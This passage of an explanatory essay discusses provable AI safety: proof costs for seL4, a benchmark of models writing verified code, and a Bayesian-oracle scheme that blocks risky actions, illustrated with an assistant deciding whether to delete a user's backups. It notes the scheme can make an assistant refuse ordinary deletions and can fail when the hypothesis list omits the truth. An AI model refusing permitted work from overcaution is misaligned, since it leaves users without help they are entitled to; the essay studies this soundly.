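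How much this matters depends on the task. A file system is a program, so a world model can describe it almost exactly, though the disk it runs on can still fail. The office worker is much harder to describe. Proving that anyone can restore any deleted file doesn't require a model of her, but proving that the assistant deletes only what she doesn't want would require a complete one. Defenders of the approach can fairly reply that every safety argument relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing a proof at least requires stating them.

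Proofs are taking less human work to produce. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. It had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one programming language, Dafny, and 27% in another, Lean. Newer models probably do better. But the researchers supplied the specifications, and nobody knows how to write such a specification for a DWIM assistant.

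### Bounding the risk of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what an AI can guarantee when it doesn't know which theory of the world is true. They propose keeping many theories, weighting them by the evidence, and judging each action by a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. The system blocks the action if it is too risky under that theory.

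In a simple version of the guarantee, the true theory is on the list and the AI gives it a prior probability of p. The chance that its probability ever falls below δ × p is at most δ, however long the AI collects evidence. So an AI that considers every theory above that threshold has at most a δ chance of ever discarding the true theory.

Take the two hypotheses about the user's backups again, each with a prior of 0.5, and set δ at 1%, so that the threshold is 0.5%. This time she deletes her backups, and each deletion divides the odds on safekeeping by 4:

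| Backups deleted in a row | Probability that she wants safekeeping | Does the AI still consider it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Yes |
| 2 | 5.9% | Yes |
| 3 | 1.5% | Yes |
| 4 | 0.4% | No |

After the office worker has deleted three backups, the AI is 98.5% sure that she only wants space, but it still has to treat deleting another as harmful. It may delete one itself only after she has deleted four. This is a principled way for an assistant to stay unsure, and it protects her more than acting on the most likely hypothesis would.

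When the list of theories is long, this protection can make the assistant too cautious to be useful. If the true theory has a prior of one in a billion, the threshold with the same δ is one in 100 billion, and many theories that predict harm will stay above it. The assistant might then refuse to delete anything. Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a realistic number of theories. A neural network could estimate them, but then the guarantee would also depend on the network's errors.

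The guarantee also requires a definition of harm and a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. Suppose the simulated users delete backups whatever their goal is, and the developers never listed that possibility. The AI will drop the safekeeping hypothesis after four simulated deletions, and it will have a valid proof that the risk of dropping it wrongly was at most 1%.
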